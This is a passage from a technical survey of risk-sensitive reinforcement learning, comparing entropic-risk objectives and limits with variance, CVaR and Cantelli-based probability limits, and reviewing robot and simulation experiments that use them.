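| Simulator, first analysis | recursive | exp(2 beta L) | exp(beta L) |
| Simulator, October 2026 | recursive | exp(beta L) | exp(beta L) |
| Fixed dataset | recursive | exp(beta L) | exp(beta L) |
| Episodes | total return | exp(beta G) | exp(beta G) |

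The lower bounds apply to the hardest problem of a given size, so they don't rule out fast learning in a particular environment. Policy B, whose accidents are frequent, is an easy case. But the exponent in the bounds is beta times the largest possible return, and a rare disaster noticeably affects the entropic risk only when that product is large. A designer who raises beta to guard against rarer disasters should expect to need much more data.

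### Weighting whole runs by their exponentials

The algorithms above keep a separate estimate for every state and action, which is impossible for a robot with continuous joint angles. *Policy gradient* methods instead represent the policy as a function with parameters theta, often a neural network, and adjust theta in the direction that improves the objective.

For the entropic risk, the gradient follows from differentiating the logarithm. If p(run) is the probability of a run under the current policy, then

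gradient of rho_beta(C) = (1/beta) E[ exp(beta (C − rho_beta(C))) × gradient of log p(run) ].

The exponential in this formula is the weight of a run, and the weights average to 1. For policy B at beta = 0.01, a run with an accident has weight 2.32 and any other run has weight 0.85. At beta = 0.1, the weights are 10.0 and 0.0005, so the agent learns almost entirely from runs with accidents. If the agent estimates the weights from a batch without accidents, they all equal 1 and don't help it identify safer actions.

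Nass and colleagues used this gradient in 2019 for a robot that plays badminton. Their method learns a normal distribution over the controller's parameters, draws new parameters for every trial, and shifts the distribution towards those that perform well. As beta tends to zero, the gradient becomes the ordinary policy gradient with the average return subtracted, a common way to reduce noise.

This design causes a problem for risk-averse learning because drawing random parameters makes the returns vary, and the entropic objective treats that variation as risk. In a one-dimensional example, the risk-averse update always reduced the spread of the parameters. An agent can therefore stop exploring before it has found a good policy.

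Nass and colleagues first tried a simplified model in which a racket hits a shuttlecock along a parabola towards a target, and the cost is the distance from the target. As beta rose, the landing position varied less and the hits became slower. With extreme risk aversion, the shots fell short of the target. The variance of the cost showed no such clear trend.

They then simulated a Barrett WAM, a robot arm with a racket, for 150 rounds of 35 trials and repeated this with five random seeds. The shuttlecock followed the same path every time. Policies trained with beta = 1 or 2 had a higher average return than the risk-neutral policy. But the variance results were too noisy to interpret, and the more risk-averse policies hit faster, the opposite of the result in the simplified model.

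In a longer training run over a wider area, the best controller was risk-neutral and returned 95% of serves. The researchers transferred this controller to the physical robot, where it returned a shuttlecock. They reported "limited success" in learning risk-sensitive movements on the real robot, and blamed the hardware and the mixing of exploration with risk. The work therefore establishes a usable gradient formula but provides little evidence that entropic training makes a physical robot safer.

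### Learning at every step instead of after every run

Whole-run weights are noisy because they combine the effects of every action and random event in a run. An *actor-critic* method avoids this by training a critic, which predicts future returns, together with an actor, the policy, which uses those predictions to improve. Noorani and colleagues built a critic for exponential objectives. It uses the exponential Bellman equation to update its estimate of the average exponential after each step, rather than only at the end of a run.

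They tested their agents in altered simulators, measuring the CVaR of the total reward, and reported that exponential training could speed up learning and make results vary less. The pole-length experiment described earlier is one of these tests. The results support using exponential training to make agents robust, but they come from small simulated tasks, and this critic proved numerically fragile in later experiments.

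Granados and Pacheco introduced a more stable algorithm, the *risk-sensitive exponential actor-critic* (rsEAC), at the AAAI conference in 2026. Its theoretical basis is a gradient formula that works step by step. With beta positive for risk aversion, write V(x) for the entropic value of the future return from state x, and Q(x, a) for its value if the agent first takes action a. For a policy without randomness, where theta affects only the choice of action, Q is

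Q(x, a) = r(x, a) − (1/beta) log[ sum over x' of p(x'|x, a) exp(−beta V(x')) ].

Differentiating the logarithm gives an average of the gradients of V(x'), in which each next state has the weight

p*(x'|x, a) = p(x'|x, a) exp(−beta V(x')) / (sum of the same terms over all next states).

These are tilted transition probabilities, which make bad next states more likely. Repeating the step for x' and all later states gives the theorem: the gradient of the objective is the sum, over the states the agent would visit under the tilted dynamics, of

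(change in the action per unit of theta) × (change in Q per unit of action).

An agent that follows this gradient concentrates on improving its behaviour in the states it would visit if the world were more dangerous.

Granados and Pacheco also derive a version for random policies. It contains the factor exp(−beta (Q(x, a) − V(x))), which can be extremely large or small, so they use the deterministic version in their algorithm.

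The agent can't collect data from the tilted dynamics, so rsEAC averages over states stored from past experience. It also drops a term that is hard to estimate. Granados and Pacheco prove that sufficiently small updates of this kind don't make the policy worse in any state, provided that the policy has separate parameters for each state. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, which share parameters between states. With shared parameters, improving the policy in common states can make it worse in rare, dangerous ones.

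### Why exponential critics fail

The critic is the harder part to stabilise. To avoid the bias of the logarithm, it can learn the average exponential Z(x, a) = E[exp(−beta × future return)], which satisfies a linear equation that the agent can estimate from samples. But Z can be extremely small. In CartPole, the pole-balancing task, the agent earns 1 for each step, so with 100 steps remaining and beta = 1, Z is exp(−100), or about 4 × 10^−44. Standard 32-bit numbers lose precision below about 10^−38. With 50 steps remaining, Z is about 2 × 10^−22. Both values are so close to zero that predicting zero gives almost no squared error, so the gradient used to train the network vanishes.

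A risk-seeking agent has the opposite problem, because exp(100), about 3 × 10^43, exceeds the largest 32-bit floating-point number. Granados and Pacheco trained such a critic at two risk-averse and two risk-seeking settings, with risk parameters of size 0.1 and 1, for 200,000 steps each. Gradients vanished in the risk-averse cases, and predictions and gradients in the risk-seeking cases were orders of magnitude larger than those of a standard Q-network. Only one of the four settings led to an optimal policy.

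Overflow also occurs without a neural network. In a 10 × 10 grid beside a cliff, each move carries a penalty of 1, falling adds a penalty of about 10, and the agent sometimes slips. A table-based agent with moderate risk aversion learned to take a longer route away from the cliff, but at beta = 10 the values overflowed and the agent couldn't reach its destination.

### A critic that predicts logarithms

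In rsEAC, the network predicts q, the logarithm of Z, so that in the CartPole example it only has to output −100. Dividing q by −beta gives the entropic value Q. After a step with reward r, the target is y = −beta r + q(next state and action), and the training error is still measured between exponentials:

(exp(q) − exp(y))^2.

This keeps the target unbiased, but the gradient contains the factor exp(q)(exp(q) − exp(y)), which can still overflow. Granados and Pacheco rewrite it as

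exp(m) × f, where m = q + max(q, y).

The number f always lies between −1 and 1 and is zero when the prediction equals the target. All the instability now comes from exp(m). To control it, the method subtracts the same number from every m in a batch of training examples, which only rescales the gradient. This number is the smallest m in the batch for risk-averse training and the largest for risk-seeking training. The method then clips the shifted values to a fixed range, which is −5 to 5 in the robot experiments.

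With these changes, all four CartPole settings led to optimal policies. CartPole's dynamics are deterministic, so this is evidence of numerical stability but not of successful risk aversion.

Clipping can also change what the critic learns. In risk-averse training, every weight lies between 1 and exp(5), or about 148. If all the examples from a state exceed the upper limit, they receive the same weight, and the prediction settles where the average of f is zero. Since f never exceeds 1 in size, a catastrophe then has hardly more influence than an ordinary bad result. For the costs of policy B at beta = 0.1, the critic would estimate the entropic risk at about 1.2, below both the true value of 76.98 and the mean cost of 10. Clipping has no effect when the values of m in a batch span less than 5, so it is most likely to distort the critic when beta is large or when values differ greatly between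 states.

The program also departs from the theorem, which concerns the undiscounted total return, by discounting the next value by a factor of 0.99. Because it does this while keeping beta the same at every step, it optimises a form of recursive entropic risk.

### Tests on simulated robots

Granados and Pacheco ran their main tests in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In each task, they added zero-mean random noise to the reward in a marked region. The noise doesn't change the expected reward, so only a risk-averse agent has a reason to avoid the region.

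In an inverted-pendulum task with a noise standard deviation of 1, the risk-averse version of rsEAC avoided the noisy region and the risk-seeking version preferred it. Both had high average returns over five random seeds. The critic by Noorani and colleagues, which the paper calls R-AC, became numerically unstable, had low returns and showed no clear sensitivity to risk.

The harder tests used three robots that earn reward for moving fast in either direction. One direction leads into the noisy region:

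| Robot | Noisy region (horizontal position) | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | above 0.5 | 10 |
| Half-Cheetah | below −3 | 10 |
| Ant | above 0.5 | 7 |

The researchers trained each agent for a million steps with ten random seeds and evaluated it over 20 episodes every 10,000 steps. They compared rsEAC with R-AC and two other risk-averse methods: *mean-variance policy iteration* (MVPI), which penalises the variance of the reward at each step, and *mean Gini deviation*, which uses another measure of spread. To make the comparison fairer, they built all the actor-critic methods on the TD3 algorithm and gave every method the same network architecture.

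The learning curves show that rsEAC spent little time in the noisy regions and earned average returns comparable to the other methods'. It outperformed R-AC on all three robots. Its final performance was similar to MVPI's overall and better on Ant, the robot with the most complex body.

These results are good evidence that the changes to the critic make entropic training practical on standard robot simulations, but weaker evidence that it protects against rare disasters. The noise is normally distributed, so the entropic penalty for each step in the noisy region is beta/2 times the variance. Granados and Pacheco chose beta from 0.0025, 0.01 and 0.05, which for Swimmer and Half-Cheetah gives penalties of 0.125, 0.5 and 2.5 per step. A method that penalises only variance can learn the same behaviour, which may explain why MVPI did almost as well. The agent also encounters the noise on every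 visit to the region, so it never has to learn from an event that is missing from most of its data.

Granados and Pacheco acknowledge that their changes may not stabilise every problem, and that beta must be tuned for each task.

Enders, Harrison and Schiffer tested whether agents trained with their risk-sensitive soft actor-critic still perform well when conditions change after training. They report that, in a planning problem from operations research, these agents performed better after such changes than agents trained with the risk-neutral version, without losing performance under the original conditions. The derivation of their algorithm drops the variance term, so the result doesn't show that the exact entropic objective caused the improvement.

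### From an objective to a limit

All of these deep-learning and robot experiments put the entropic measure in the objective, so they are only indirect evidence about a limit d on the entropic risk of a separate cost. More direct tests include Ghosh and Moharrami's grid world, where the risk parameters were too small to have much effect, and the Half-Cheetah safety filter, where a penalty replaced the limit.

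Enforcing a limit on entropic risk requires a more accurate estimate than minimising it does. An error that affects all policies equally does not change which policy has the lowest estimated risk, but it can change whether a policy's estimate falls below a fixed limit. With twenty runs at beta = 0.1, policy B passes any non-negative limit below 70 about 12% of the time.

The exponential form of the constraint avoids the bias because the sample average of exp(beta (C − d)) − 1 is an unbiased estimate of its expected value. A learning algorithm can use this quantity to adjust the penalty weight on the constraint, but the adjustments are very uneven. With d = 50 and beta = 0.1, a run without an accident (C = 0) contributes −0.99 and a run with an accident (C = 100) contributes +147. A policy exactly at the limit has an accident about once in 149 runs. Between accidents, the weight falls by about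 as much as one accident raised it. If it reaches zero before the next accident, the agent temporarily has no incentive to avoid harm. Smaller adjustments or larger batches reduce these swings, but they also make the agent slower to respond when its policy becomes dangerous.

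## How entropic limits compare with variance, CVaR and probability limits

If an entropic limit is too hard to estimate, a designer can instead limit the cost's variance, its CVaR, or its probability of reaching a threshold. A policy that is too dangerous under one of these limits can be acceptable under another, and each limit has its own estimation problems.

### The same policies under each measure

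Every run of policy A costs 10, and one run in ten of policy B costs 100. Suppose another policy, D, uses a road where accidents are a tenth as common as in the crowd but ten times as severe, so one run in a hundred costs 1,000 and the rest cost nothing.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Policy D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Variance | 0 | 900 | 9,900 |
| CVaR, worst tenth | 10 | 100 | 100 |
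| Probability of reaching 100 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Entropic risk, beta = 0.01 | 10 | 15.86 | 539.9 |
| Entropic risk, beta = 0.1 | 10 | 76.98 | 953.9 |

Variance and entropic risk both rank D as the worst policy. CVaR over the worst tenth of runs is the same for B and D, because it averages D's one disaster with nine harmless runs. D does better than B under a limit on the probability of reaching 100. These rankings depend on the settings. For example, CVaR over the worst hundredth of runs is 100 for B and 1,000 for D.

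The right ranking depends on what the costs stand for. If a cost of 100 means that a pedestrian has died and anything above that is property damage, D is better than B because it causes fatal accidents a tenth as often. The entropic measure can also give too much weight to a severe accident. At beta = 0.01, D's entropic risk equals a certain cost of 540, which few operators would accept to avoid a 1% chance of a cost of 1,000.

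The choice of measure matters less if every accident causes the same loss. If a run has loss L with probability p and no loss otherwise, the mean and the entropic risk both rise with p, so a limit on either amounts to a limit on p. CVaR also rises with p, until p reaches the fraction of worst runs that CVaR averages over. The variance is p(1 − p)L^2, which rises until p = 0.5 and then falls. A robot that hits someone in nine runs out of ten therefore has the same variance as policy B.

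### Variance can penalise a cheaper outcome

Adding the mean to the variance doesn't fully solve this problem. Suppose one option costs 0 or 10 with equal probability, and another always costs 10. The first never costs more than the second and half the time costs less. Its mean is 5 and its variance is 25, so the mean plus half the variance is 17.5 for the first option and 10 for the second. A robot that minimises this sum would therefore choose the second option. The entropic risk at beta = 1, whose second-order expansion is the same sum, is about 9.3 for the first option and 10 for the second.

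The mean-variance criterion is therefore not monotone. For a cost of G with probability p and otherwise 0, the mean plus beta/2 times the variance exceeds G whenever beta × p × G is above 2, and in the example this product is 5. When the weight or the cost is small, the problem doesn't arise for such a gamble, and the criterion is close to the entropic one.

Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, argue that a policy with low variance can have a high risk, which they define as the probability of entering an error state, such as a pressure at which a chemical plant may explode. In their grid-world example, a policy that leads to the error states as fast as possible has no higher variance of return than one that leads to the goal.

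Geibel and Wysotzki's main example is a tank that feeds a distillation column. The controller should keep the outflow near 0.8, while random inflows change the tank's level, which must stay between 0.25 and 0.75. The reward is minus the squared deviation of the outflow from 0.8. A controller that always chooses 0.8 therefore earns 0 in every run, which is the best possible return and has zero variance. But it never reacts to the level, and with their inflow distribution the level leaves its permitted range in more than 40% of runs.

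They tried an existing risk-sensitive algorithm with the same limiting behaviour as exponential utility on the tank, and changing its risk parameter made no difference. This is a strong argument against expecting any risk measure on the *return* to prevent harm that the reward doesn't record. The argument doesn't apply to an entropic limit on a separate safety cost. If the cost is 1 when the level leaves its range and 0 otherwise, the entropic risk rises with the probability of leaving it.

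Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm maximises a weighted return minus the error probability, and raises the weight until the error probability reaches its limit. With at most 10% of runs allowed to fail, it had an average squared deviation of 0.02, compared with 0.0484 for an earlier optimisation method. Much of this advantage came from observing the tank's level, which the earlier method did not use. Without that observation, the algorithm's deviation rose to 0.0622.

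### The case for CVaR and its costs

CVaR is easier to explain than entropic risk. An operator can tell a safety board that the worst tenth of runs will have an average cost of at most 25, but few boards could interpret an entropic risk of 25 at beta = 0.01. A CVaR limit also implies a probability limit, since in this example at most a tenth of runs can exceed 25.

CVaR doesn't average an exponential of the cost, so it is finite whenever the mean cost is. For the earlier power-law cost, which exceeds x with probability 1/x^3, the CVaR over the worst tenth of runs is about 3.2, while the entropic risk is infinite at every positive beta. Because CVaR averages only the worst runs, lower costs in ordinary runs can't offset higher costs in the worst ones.

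The same focus means that learning with CVaR takes many runs. If a designer cares about the worst 2% of runs, the agent can learn about the limit from only two runs in a batch of 100. Planning is also harder, because the best policy for the CVaR of the total cost may depend on past costs and may not be time-consistent.

### Learning under a CVaR limit

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, built a CVaR limit into soft actor-critic, a learning algorithm that encourages exploration by rewarding randomness in the policy. Their method, Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic, adds a safety critic that predicts the mean and the variance of the future cost. It treats the cost as normal, which gives a simple formula:

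CVaR = mean + k × standard deviation,

where k is 1.755 for the worst tenth and 0.798 for the worst half. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit on this estimate.

In the test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal without crossing a hazard, and each step inside the hazard added 1 to the cost. The limit was 15. The table gives results from 100 test runs for each of three random seeds.

| Agent | Mean cost | Mean cost, worst tenth | Return |
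|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| Limit on mean | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| Limit on CVaR, worst 90% | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| Limit on CVaR, worst half | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| Limit on CVaR, worst tenth | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

The agent with a limit on the mean behaved much like policy B. Nearly all of its cost came from its worst tenth of runs, which were more than twice as costly as the worst tenth for the agent with no limit. Only the strictest CVaR agent kept the average cost of its worst tenth below 15, and it had the lowest return. But a CVaR over the worst 90% of runs is almost the mean, so the large gap between the agent with that limit and the one with a limit on the mean probably reflects differences in training as well as in the limits. Three seeds are too few to separate these two effects.

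The normal formula can also understate the tail. For policy B, it puts the CVaR of the worst tenth at 62.6 instead of 100. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, therefore added a version whose critic predicts the quantiles of the cost. They compared the two in three navigation tasks with ten seeds each. The limits were 8 in the first task and 25 in the others, and here they applied to the worst half of runs:

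| Task (limit) | Worst-half cost, normal critic | Worst-half cost, quantile critic | Return, normal critic | Return, quantile critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StaticEnv (8) | 7.30 | 7.18 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| PointGoal (25) | 38.29 | 22.60 | 19.50 | 9.23 |
| CarButton (25) | 62.97 | 20.13 | 7.06 | 0.64 |

The quantile critic met every limit, while the normal critic failed in the two harder tasks. Safety greatly reduced the return. In CarButton, the safe agent's return was 97% lower than the unconstrained agent's return of 21.36.

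The shape of the normal distribution can't be the whole explanation. With a limit on the mean alone, which doesn't depend on the tail's shape, the agent with the normal critic still had mean costs of 40.39 and 65.03 in the two harder tasks. Its multiplier settled at a small value, which suggests that the critic underestimated even the mean. The quantile critic seems to have improved learning in general, so the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of a better tail estimate.

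### A current CVaR method

Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) point out in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* that if the critic in the earlier design underestimates the tail early in training, the multiplier stays too low and the agent continues to break the limit. Their method also uses a quantile critic to train the policy, but it adjusts the multiplier with the CVaR of recently completed episodes. For the reward, it trains several critics and adds random noise to their updates, a technique based on Langevin dynamics, so that the critics don't all settle on the same poor solution.

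The error in the critic's CVaR estimate is at most delta/sqrt(alpha), where delta is the root-mean-square error of the critic's quantiles and alpha is the fraction of runs in the tail. If delta is 1, the CVaR over the worst 2% of runs could be wrong by up to about 7.

The main experiment covered ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds and a cost limit of 25. Keswani and colleagues report the lowest cost in seven of the ten, including a tie at zero with Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic in one. Some of the results are:

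| Task | Cost, Langevin method | Cost, Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic | Return, Langevin method | Return, Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 3.57 | 10.60 | 3,104 | 2,846 |
| Walker, speed limit | 5.10 | 29.10 | 3,004 | 2,705 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 12.53 | 15.40 | 1,293 | 1,040 |
| Car, navigation to goal | 10.07 | 6.80 | 22.16 | 10.34 |
| Point, navigation to goal | 16.93 | 3.17 | 11.04 | 5.48 |

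The new method was strongest in the speed-limit tasks. In the two navigation tasks, it had higher costs than the older method but about twice the return, and both methods stayed within the limit.

The method limits CVaR, but these costs are means, so the comparison doesn't show how bad the worst runs were. In another test, lowering the CVaR fraction from 1 to 0.2 reduced the average cost during training, and returns remained competitive. But in a driving simulator with random traffic, no method met the limit of 0.1. Keswani and colleagues attribute this to unavoidable randomness in the traffic.

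### Probability limits and Cantelli's inequality

Operators often want to limit the probability of exceeding a threshold. The main weakness of this probability as a risk measure is that it ignores how far a run exceeds the threshold. It is also hard to learn from, because a run that almost reaches the threshold counts the same as one that stays far below it. Confirming with 95% confidence that at most 2% of runs exceed the threshold takes about 150 runs, none of which exceeds it.

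Cantelli's inequality avoids counting failures. It bounds the probability using only the mean mu and the standard deviation sigma of the cost. For any distance x above the mean and any u that is zero or more, (C − mu + u)^2 is at least (x + u)^2 whenever C is at least mu + x. Hence

P(C ≥ mu + x) ≤ E[(C − mu + u)^2]/(x + u)^2 = (sigma^2 + u^2)/(x + u)^2.

The right side is lowest at u = sigma^2/x, which gives

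P(C ≥ mu + x) ≤ sigma^2/(sigma^2 + x^2).

For any distribution with a finite variance, the probability of a cost at least three standard deviations above the mean is at most 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. Policy B reaches this bound exactly, because a cost of 100 is three standard deviations above its mean of 10 and has probability 0.1. The mean and variance alone therefore cannot give a tighter bound. For a normally distributed cost, though, the bound is about 74 times the true probability.

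This looseness matters when a designer turns the bound into a limit. Suppose the cost is normal and at most 2% of runs may exceed the threshold. The mean must then lie below the threshold by at least the following distance:

| Method | Standard deviations below the threshold |
|---|---|
| Exact probability | 2.05 |
| CVaR, worst 2% | 2.42 |
| Chernoff bound with the best beta | 2.80 |
| Cantelli's inequality | 7.00 |

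The Chernoff bound, which uses entropic risk, is therefore much less restrictive than Cantelli's inequality when tails are light. When tails are heavy, Cantelli's inequality can be the less restrictive of the two. For example, a lognormal cost has infinite entropic risk at every positive beta, so the Chernoff bound is uninformative, while Cantelli's inequality still applies.

A Cantelli limit is also not monotone. At 2%, it requires the mean plus seven standard deviations to stay at or below the threshold. The gamble that costs 0 or 10 has a mean and a standard deviation of 5, so it fails any threshold below 40 even though it never costs more than 10.

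### Learning under a Cantelli limit

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, use the inequality to train agents under a probability limit. Their algorithm, called Canary, extends Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a method that changes the policy only slightly at each update to bound how far the new policy can break a limit. To estimate the variance, Canary needs the mean of the squared total cost. Without discounting, the square splits into one term per step:

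C^2 = sum over t of (c_t^2 + 2 k_t c_t),

where c_t is the cost of step t and k_t is the cost accumulated before it. The agent's state must include k_t, just as it must when the exponential of the total cost is split into steps. If no small update can meet the limit, Canary gives up reward for that update and reduces the violation instead.

Tangri and Calliess ran tests with a four-legged robot with a limited battery (EcoAnt), a robot that must avoid hazards on the way to a goal (PointGoal), and a small frozen lake with dangerous tiles (IcyLake). The constraint allowed at most 2% of runs to exceed the cost threshold. The comparison included CPO with a count of failures and a CVaR version of CPO. They ran 30 seeds and counted a seed as safe if its average failure rate over the second half of training was at most 2%.

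| Task (threshold) | Limit | Failure rate | Safe seeds | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt (150) | Cantelli | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| EcoAnt (150) | CVaR | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| EcoAnt (150) | Failure count | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| PointGoal (100) | Cantelli | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| PointGoal (100) | CVaR | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| PointGoal (100) | Failure count | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| IcyLake (5.5) | Cantelli | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
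| IcyLake (5.5) | CVaR | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
| IcyLake (5.5) | Failure count | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |

Canary had the lowest failure rate in every task. It had the most safe seeds in two tasks and tied with the CVaR method in PointGoal. However, it earned the least reward of these three methods. In EcoAnt, it earned 94% less than an agent without a limit, which earned 1,321.

Cantelli's inequality did not certify the result in EcoAnt or PointGoal, where every seed ended up violating the Cantelli condition. The median distance between the mean cost and the threshold was 6.1 standard deviations in EcoAnt and 5.0 in PointGoal instead of the required 7, which guarantees only that the failure rates are at most about 2.6% and 3.8%. The actual failure rates were lower because the bound was loose for these cost distributions. The distributions weren't normal, however, and a normal distribution with the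 same mean and variance would have predicted failure rates up to six orders of magnitude lower than the actual ones. A normal approximation is therefore unreliable for judging the risk of rare events.

Tangri and Calliess also explain why the other estimates become noisy. With n runs, the relative variance of a failure count scales as 1/(pn), where p is the failure probability, and that of a CVaR estimate over the worst fraction alpha scales as 1/(alpha × n). For the Cantelli estimate, it scales as 1/(fn), where f is the probability that a run has any cost. If the cost is battery use and every run uses some, f is 1 and the estimate stays stable however small the permitted failure rate is.

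That advantage disappears when accidents are the only source of cost. For policy B, f and p are both 0.1, and every method, including an entropic one, has to estimate how often the robot hits someone. Frequent small costs also help with the entropic measure, but only at moderate beta, because at large beta a few extreme runs dominate the average.

### Why the experiments don't rank the limits

None of these CVaR and Cantelli experiments includes an entropic limit, and the earlier experiments with OCE limits tested only CVaR. Granados and Pacheco compared entropic training with a variance penalty, but they used both as objectives rather than limits, and with normal noise, for which the two penalties agree. We therefore can't tell from this evidence whether an entropic limit would have produced safer agents or more reward.

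Comparing results across papers doesn't help much, because the tasks and cost budgets differ. In PointGoal, Yang and colleagues limit the CVaR of the cost to 25, while Tangri and Calliess use a rewritten version in which 2% of runs may exceed a cost of 100. Even the same method can produce different results under the same nominal limit. Yang and colleagues report a mean cost of 20.80 and a return of 9.23 for their quantile critic in PointGoal. Keswani and colleagues report a mean cost of 3.17 and a return of 5.48 for Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic with a quantile critic in their version of the task. Differences in software, CVaR fraction and training settings could all contribute.

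A fair test would change only the limit and keep the learning algorithm, the task and the number of training steps the same. The limits would also need to be about equally strict, so an experimenter could tune each one until 2% of runs exceed the same cost threshold. The experimenter could then compare the reward and the average cost of the runs that exceed it. For the entropic limit, this means tuning both beta and d, and the right beta depends on the units of cost.

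### Which limit suits which danger

A variance limit is most useful when the fluctuation itself does harm, as with an unsteady flow into a distillation column, or when costs are close to normally distributed. It requires only the first two moments, which an agent can estimate from all its runs. Cantelli's inequality extends the use of variance limits to costs whose distribution is unknown, if the operator can accept a large safety margin.

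A probability limit is the natural choice when the harm depends only on whether the system crosses a threshold. For example, a motor that burns out at a certain temperature is equally broken at any higher temperature. The limit is also easy to audit, because an inspector can count failures without agreement on how bad each one is.

CVaR is better when severity matters and the tail may be heavy, or when people outside the engineering team have to set the limit. The designer must still pick a tail fraction small enough to separate policies such as B and D, and collect enough runs to estimate CVaR at that fraction.

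An entropic limit works best for a system whose costs are bounded and build up over many steps, and which has a reliable simulator or model. It distinguishes bad runs from catastrophic ones without a cut-off, and it bounds the average cost under moderate model errors. It is also easy to divide among independent robots. If ten such robots each follow policy B, the entropic risk of their total cost at beta = 0.01 is exactly ten times one robot's 15.86, so an operator can split a fleet-wide limit into ten separate ones without making it stricter. Over the worst tenth of outcomes, the CVaR of the fleet's total cost is about 285, while the robots' separate CVaRs add up to 1,000. Splitting a CVaR limit in the same way would be safe, but it would rule out many acceptable fleets.
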